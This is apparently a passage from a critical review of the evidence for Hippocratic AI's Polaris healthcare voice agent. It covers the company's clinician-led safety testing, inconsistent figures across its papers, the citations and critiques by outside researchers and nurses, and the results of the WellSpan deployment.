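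Hippocratic AI also reports that Polaris 5.0 scored much higher than Polaris 4.0, rising from 87.19% to 99.95% on drug safety and from 95.56% to 99.75% on escalation. The Polaris 4.0 scores are far below the error-free rates of more than 99.9% that the 2026 paper reports for its specialists. The test cases may be harder than ordinary calls. The comparison between the two versions may also be uneven, because *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* lists only the main model of Polaris 4.0, without its specialists, but tests Polaris 5.0 with and without them.

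### RWE-LLM

The 2024 paper ended by announcing a further phase of testing with several thousand clinicians. In *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (2025), Bhimani, the company's chief medical officer, reported on 307,038 calls by 6,234 American clinicians with an average of 11.5 years of experience. The programme tests the system's output instead of relying on the quality of its training data.

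The review has three tiers. Clinicians first talk to the agent and flag anything that worries them. Nurses at the company then decide whether each concern is valid and how serious it is. Physicians in emergency medicine and primary care settle the difficult cases. The company uses the findings to change the system and then tests it again.

The second and third tiers can dismiss false alarms, but they don't look for errors that the first clinician missed. If clinicians noticed only 80% of errors, a measured error rate of 0.62% would mean a true rate of about 0.78%. Having a second clinician review a random sample of unflagged calls would show how many errors the first tier misses.

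The share of calls with correct advice rose from about 80% before Polaris to 99.38% for Polaris 3.0. The 2026 paper adds a figure for Polaris 4.0 and gives a different figure for Polaris 1.0.

| Version | Correct advice (2025 report) | Correct advice (2026 paper) | Severe harm (2025 report) | Severe harm (2026 paper) | Risk of death (2026 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 93.23% | 0.06% | 0.32% | 0.06% |
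| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 98.75% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 99.38% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 4.0 | – | 99.90% | – | 0.00% | 0.00% |

### Two scores for the first version

The 2025 score for Polaris 1.0 is close to the results in the 2024 paper, where nurses found nothing incorrect in 96.94% of their ratings and physicians found nothing incorrect in 96.20% of theirs. In the 2026 paper, the error rate is 6.77%, more than double the earlier 3.21%. That paper also lists a 0.06% rate of advice that could have led to death, while the 2024 paper lists no such cases.

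The change also reverses the trend between the first two versions, from a rise in severe harm (0.06% to 0.10%) in the 2025 figures to a fall (0.32% to 0.10%) in the 2026 figures. The scores for Polaris 2.0 and 3.0 stayed the same. The 2026 paper doesn't explain the revision, and the abstract of the preprint *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* gives only the earlier score.

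Elsewhere, the 2026 paper gives another set of results for RWE-LLM. The final version gave correct advice 99.58% of the time (confidence interval 99.53% to 99.63%), a figure that matches none of the versions in the table. An early version had rates of 0.33% for severe harm and 0.05% for risk of death. Unlike the 2024 results, these have confidence intervals, and their widths imply roughly 13,000 calls for the early version and 60,000 for the final one.

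The 2026 paper compares every version of Polaris with "human clinicians" who gave correct advice 81.16% of the time, but that whole row of figures is identical to the 2024 results for human nurses. The comparison therefore still depends on calls that 60 nurses rated in the first study, while Polaris 4.0's score comes from all connected calls, according to the paper. Hippocratic AI nevertheless advertises Polaris 4 as clinically safer than the average human clinician doing the same tasks. A fair comparison would need new calls by human nurses, with the same cases and the same three tiers of review.

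If the 2026 figures are right, Polaris 1.0 still made fewer errors than the nurses overall, but 0.38% of its advice risked severe harm or death. The nurses would have needed nearly 800 calls without such an error to show that their rate was lower.

The company's documents also disagree about the size of the programme. Bhimani gives 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians, while the 2026 paper gives 6,294 nurses, 233 physicians and 306,965 calls. Growth can't explain the difference, because the 2026 paper lists more nurses but fewer physicians and calls. It also gives totals of more than 7,000 clinicians and 500,000 test calls. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* gives more than 7,500 clinicians and 725,000 calls, and the company's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* gives 7,700 and 775,000. These rising totals could reflect continued testing.

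More importantly, Hippocratic AI has given conflicting accounts of who was on the calls. Its *Clinical Research* describes the 307,000 conversations as real patient calls. But in the press release for Polaris 3.0, the company called them test calls by clinicians it had hired and counted its 1.85 million patient calls separately.

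## How did people outside the company judge it?

No outside team appears to have published its own test of Polaris. The 2024 paper also seems not to have been peer reviewed, since Mukherjee and colleagues still cite it as a preprint in their 2026 paper.

Medical AI researchers cite the paper fairly often, but usually in a sentence or two. A few commentators have criticised the company's evidence at greater length, in newsletters and a podcast. A nurses' union official on the same podcast objected more to handing nurses' work to software than to the evidence.

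### What researchers took from the paper

Most outside papers cited Polaris for its architecture. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), a paper on the diagnostic system AMIE, describes Polaris's specialist agents in one sentence and calls its results compared with nurses "promising". The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) presents Polaris as an example of safety-oriented design and repeats the number of clinicians who played patients. It also describes patient-facing systems in general as less mature. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a general review, lists the paper in its references.

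Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) assessed Polaris more systematically in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*. They rated 49 systems on 29 features as fully, partially or not implemented, based on the published descriptions. Polaris received the top rating for dividing work among agents and for central coordination. It was one of a handful of systems with the top rating for keeping a human in the loop, and the only one with even a partial rating for dealing with drift, the loss of accuracy as patients or medical practice change.

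Two of Polaris's top ratings look generous. One is for having a human in the loop, which Vatsal and colleagues define as someone who can approve or redirect the agent while it works. In Polaris, models decide when to involve a nurse, and nobody approves the replies on the other calls. The other rating is for resolving conflicts between agents, which the rubric defines as automatic detection followed by a structured procedure, but Algorithm 1 contains no such procedure.

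Some citations credit the paper with findings it doesn't contain. *A Survey of LLM-based Agents in Medicine* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites it with two other sources for the claim that automating non-diagnostic tasks reduces clinicians' workload while maintaining service quality. Wang and colleagues add that such systems have measurably improved efficiency and patient satisfaction. The Polaris paper didn't measure workload or real patients' satisfaction. The survey also classifies Polaris as a sequential chain of tasks, although its specialist models work in parallel, and lists it under both diagnosis and non-diagnostic services.

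Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025) examine the company's later evidence in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*. They are optimistic about the technology but call the RWE-LLM results preliminary because the study had not passed peer review. Later in the article, they write less cautiously that one large study "has shown the safety" of such agents.

Adams and colleagues sort the work of voice agents by risk. They rate scheduling and billing as low-risk, reminders and preventive outreach as moderate, and medical advice and triage as high. Many of Polaris's calls about doses and symptoms would be high-risk on this scale, although the 2024 paper describes its conversations as low-risk. The difference matters because Adams and colleagues would accept usability tests and similar studies for administrative work, but want randomised trials for high-risk uses such as recommending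 treatment.

### Can anyone else test a closed system?

Thomas Dinsmore, who writes a Substack newsletter, criticised the company in a 2025 essay, *No Bots, Please*. The essay is about Polaris 3.0 and the business behind it, but its two main objections to the evidence also apply to the 2024 paper. The first is that doctors and nurses played the patients, so the company's safety panel included no real patients. The second is that no one should trust a vendor to benchmark its own product. Dinsmore says the results need outside confirmation, but considers this impossible for a proprietary model.

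Hippocratic AI could let an independent team make calls to Polaris and grade them without releasing its models. GPT-4 is also proprietary, but outside researchers can test it because OpenAI sells access. In July 2024, Hippocratic AI's website invited visitors to test its AI. But a visitor who tries a demonstration can't see what the specialist models advised, and may not know which version is answering or whether it has a health record to consult.

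The company's recorded demonstrations are even weaker evidence. In *Are Hippocratic AI and AI “nurses” the wave of the future*, the editor of the trade site Telecare Aware found the agents warm and "uncannily human". But the nurses playing the patients didn't bring up several conditions at once or stray far from the expected answers.

Dinsmore also doubts that hospitals were paying for the product, because the company's website called them partners who were helping to make the AI safe. Telecare Aware's editor claims to be able to confirm this personally. If both are right, the company's long list of partners is evidence that hospitals were willing to try Polaris, but not that they thought it was worth buying.

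Dinsmore also argues that an agent that educates patients would free fewer nursing hours than the size of the staffing shortage suggests. Registered nurses spend relatively little of their time on patient education, he says, and a McKinsey study found that they spend the most on updating records. He thinks better pay and working conditions would do more to end the shortage.

### Real patients at WellSpan

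WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, began using a Polaris agent called Ana in September 2024. By September 2025, Ana had held nearly 2 million conversations with patients, according to Mukherjee and colleagues. But Dinsmore's objection was about the safety tests, which the published results from WellSpan do not cover.

Mukherjee and colleagues take their WellSpan figures from a manuscript that employees of WellSpan and Hippocratic AI submitted to the journal *NEJM Catalyst*. The screening results come from a 2025 study by Bhimani, Baker and colleagues, *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities*, in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Most of the study's authors worked for WellSpan or Hippocratic AI, and six had also worked on the 2024 Polaris paper. According to Dinsmore, WellSpan also invested in Hippocratic AI in its January 2025 funding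 round.

| Programme | Patients | Reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel-cancer screening, Spanish speakers | 517 | 69.6% | 18.2% accepted a test kit |
| Bowel-cancer screening, English speakers | 1,361 | 53.0% | 7.1% accepted a test kit |
| Preparation for a colonoscopy | 1,627 | – | 30.8% completed full conversations |
| Normal mammogram results | 11,000 | 45.6% | 24.9% completed full conversations |

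The colonoscopy patients had opted in to a series of coaching calls, so the completion rate of 30.8% is less impressive than it might seem. Of the 460 patients who rated the service, 65.9% gave a score of 9 or 10 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it. But the 460 were only 28% of the patients who opted in, and people who hang up early are probably less likely to leave a rating.

The screening study covers calls made over nine days in September 2024 to patients who were due for a test and had no active online profile with WellSpan. Spanish speakers accepted kits at a higher rate than English speakers, partly because Ana reached more of them. Even among patients it reached, about 26% of Spanish speakers accepted a kit, compared with about 13% of English speakers.

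It is harder to say why Spanish speakers accepted more often. Bhimani and colleagues found that they had about twice the odds of accepting a kit after adjusting for age, sex, location and call length (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.02). But accepting a kit probably makes a call longer, so adjusting for length could distort the estimate. The study also had no human callers for comparison, and bilingual staff might have done as well or better.

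Bhimani and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many patients completed the test, so the study can't show that the calls increased screening or prevented any cancers. There is also some doubt about which version made the calls, because the study names Polaris 3.0, which Hippocratic AI didn't announce until six months later.

These results don't measure harm, and the only harm figures for live calls come from the company's own reviews. The screening study counted patients reached, minutes on the phone and kits accepted. The account of the wider deployment adds satisfaction and workload, but gives no rate of wrong advice or missed emergencies at WellSpan. Mukherjee and colleagues also describe a separate study of 5,590 older adults in a blood pressure monitoring programme. It found that patients completed more calls after a welcome call from the agent, which is also a measure of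 engagement.

Most of Ana's calls also seem to have been much shorter than those in the 2024 paper, which often lasted more than 20 minutes. Mark Kandrysawtz, WellSpan's chief innovation officer and the first author of the *NEJM Catalyst* manuscript, told HealthLeaders that Ana had made about 6,300 calls before March 2025. In that month alone, it handled more than 260,000 calls totaling over 12,000 hours, an average of about 2.8 minutes each. WellSpan's latest figures (2026), more than 160,000 calls and 7,000 hours a month, give an average of about 2.6 minutes. These totals could include many long clinical calls, but most of the experience with real patients seems to come from brief, routine ones.

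The largest benefit that Mukherjee and colleagues report was in WellSpan's primary care call centres. These had served half of the system's primary care practices, and with Ana they served all. Ana first answered questions about opening hours and parking, then began booking appointments, and eventually handled more than half of those made by phone. Fewer than 3% of patients refused to talk to it. Its weekly talk time matched the workload of 28 full-time call centre specialists. This helped patients who would otherwise have waited on hold, but it supports Dinsmore's point about the shortage, because most of the work Ana took over was not nursing.

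According to Fierce Healthcare's *WellSpan Health, Hippocratic AI ink ‘multi-year’ partnership*, the two organizations now also plan to try out voice agents on triage, which Adams and colleagues class as high-risk.

### "Why don't we just hire people?"

Michelle Mahon is director of nursing practice at National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses. She discussed Hippocratic AI with the linguist Emily Bender and the AI researcher Alex Hanna in a July 2024 podcast episode, *Chatbots Aren't Nurses* (Bender and Hanna, 2024). They spent most of the episode on a Forbes article by the physician Robert Pearl and on the company's website, and discussed the Polaris paper only briefly.

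Pearl wrote that the agents beat nurses by 16% at judging how medicines affect lab values, by 24% at detecting overdoses of over-the-counter medicines and by 43% at spotting over-the-counter medicines that are unsuitable for a patient's condition. Bender and Hanna objected that these were company figures with no outside verification, and Mahon complained that the source was missing. The published source is the 2024 paper, where the percentage-point gaps between Polaris and the nurses closely match Pearl's figures. Hanna found the paper during the episode and noted that it had not been peer reviewed. Their suspicion was still reasonable because the paper reports little about those tests.

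Another of their criticisms applies only to Pearl's article, which described the agents as designed to make new diagnoses. Bender replied that three tests on medicines couldn't support such a claim. Mukherjee and colleagues never made that claim, and Mahon noticed that the company's website ruled out diagnosis.

Mahon's main objection doesn't depend on whether the scores are correct. She compared the agent to a drug handbook with a face, and argued that looking up interactions is a small part of nursing. Patients often don't know the right words for what is wrong, and a nurse works out what they mean. Mukherjee and colleagues want Polaris to do this too, as in their example of the patient whose shoes no longer fit. But nurses and physicians played the patients in their main study, and they know the right words, so the study is a poor test of the skill Mahon described.

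Mahon was most worried about patients at home. Someone who starts bleeding the night before a procedure might call the agent, mistake it for a person and believe they are getting real help. The patient's safety would depend on the escalation specialist, which the 2024 paper didn't score separately. She also questioned the reliance on health records, since the hospital chain Ascension had lost access to its records system for almost six weeks that spring. A similar outage would disable Polaris's checks on prescribed doses.

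Much of the episode was about labour. The website advertised agents for less than $9 an hour, while Pearl put the median pay of American nurses at $39.05. Mahon objected that the comparison treated everything else nurses do as worthless, and she asked why hospitals don't simply hire people. Hanna urged nurses to stop evaluating a product that could replace them. Bender expected nurses to end up correcting the software's mistakes. Sergei Polevikov, another critic whose work Telecare Aware summarises, makes a related point in the title of an article about $45-an-hour nurses "babysitting" $9-an-hour AI ones. The low hourly price is misleading if each call needs much supervision.

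Mahon speaks for a union with a clear interest in protecting nurses' jobs. Other nurses have been willing to work with the company, and many played patients in the 2024 study, though that doesn't mean they endorsed the product.

Munjal Shah replied, in part, that he won't call an AI agent a nurse, a title that the law reserves for people with a licence. This doesn't address Mahon's concern, which is about who does the work. She and the podcast's hosts had already noticed that the website avoided the word "nurse" while offering agents for jobs that nurses do, such as follow-up calls after heart failure.

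Shah also concedes part of her case. According to the summary of his NEJM AI Grand Rounds interview, he describes a use in hospice care where the technology fell short of the emotional support families needed. The 2024 ratings of Polaris's bedside manner came from clinicians acting out a case, not from people who were losing a relative.
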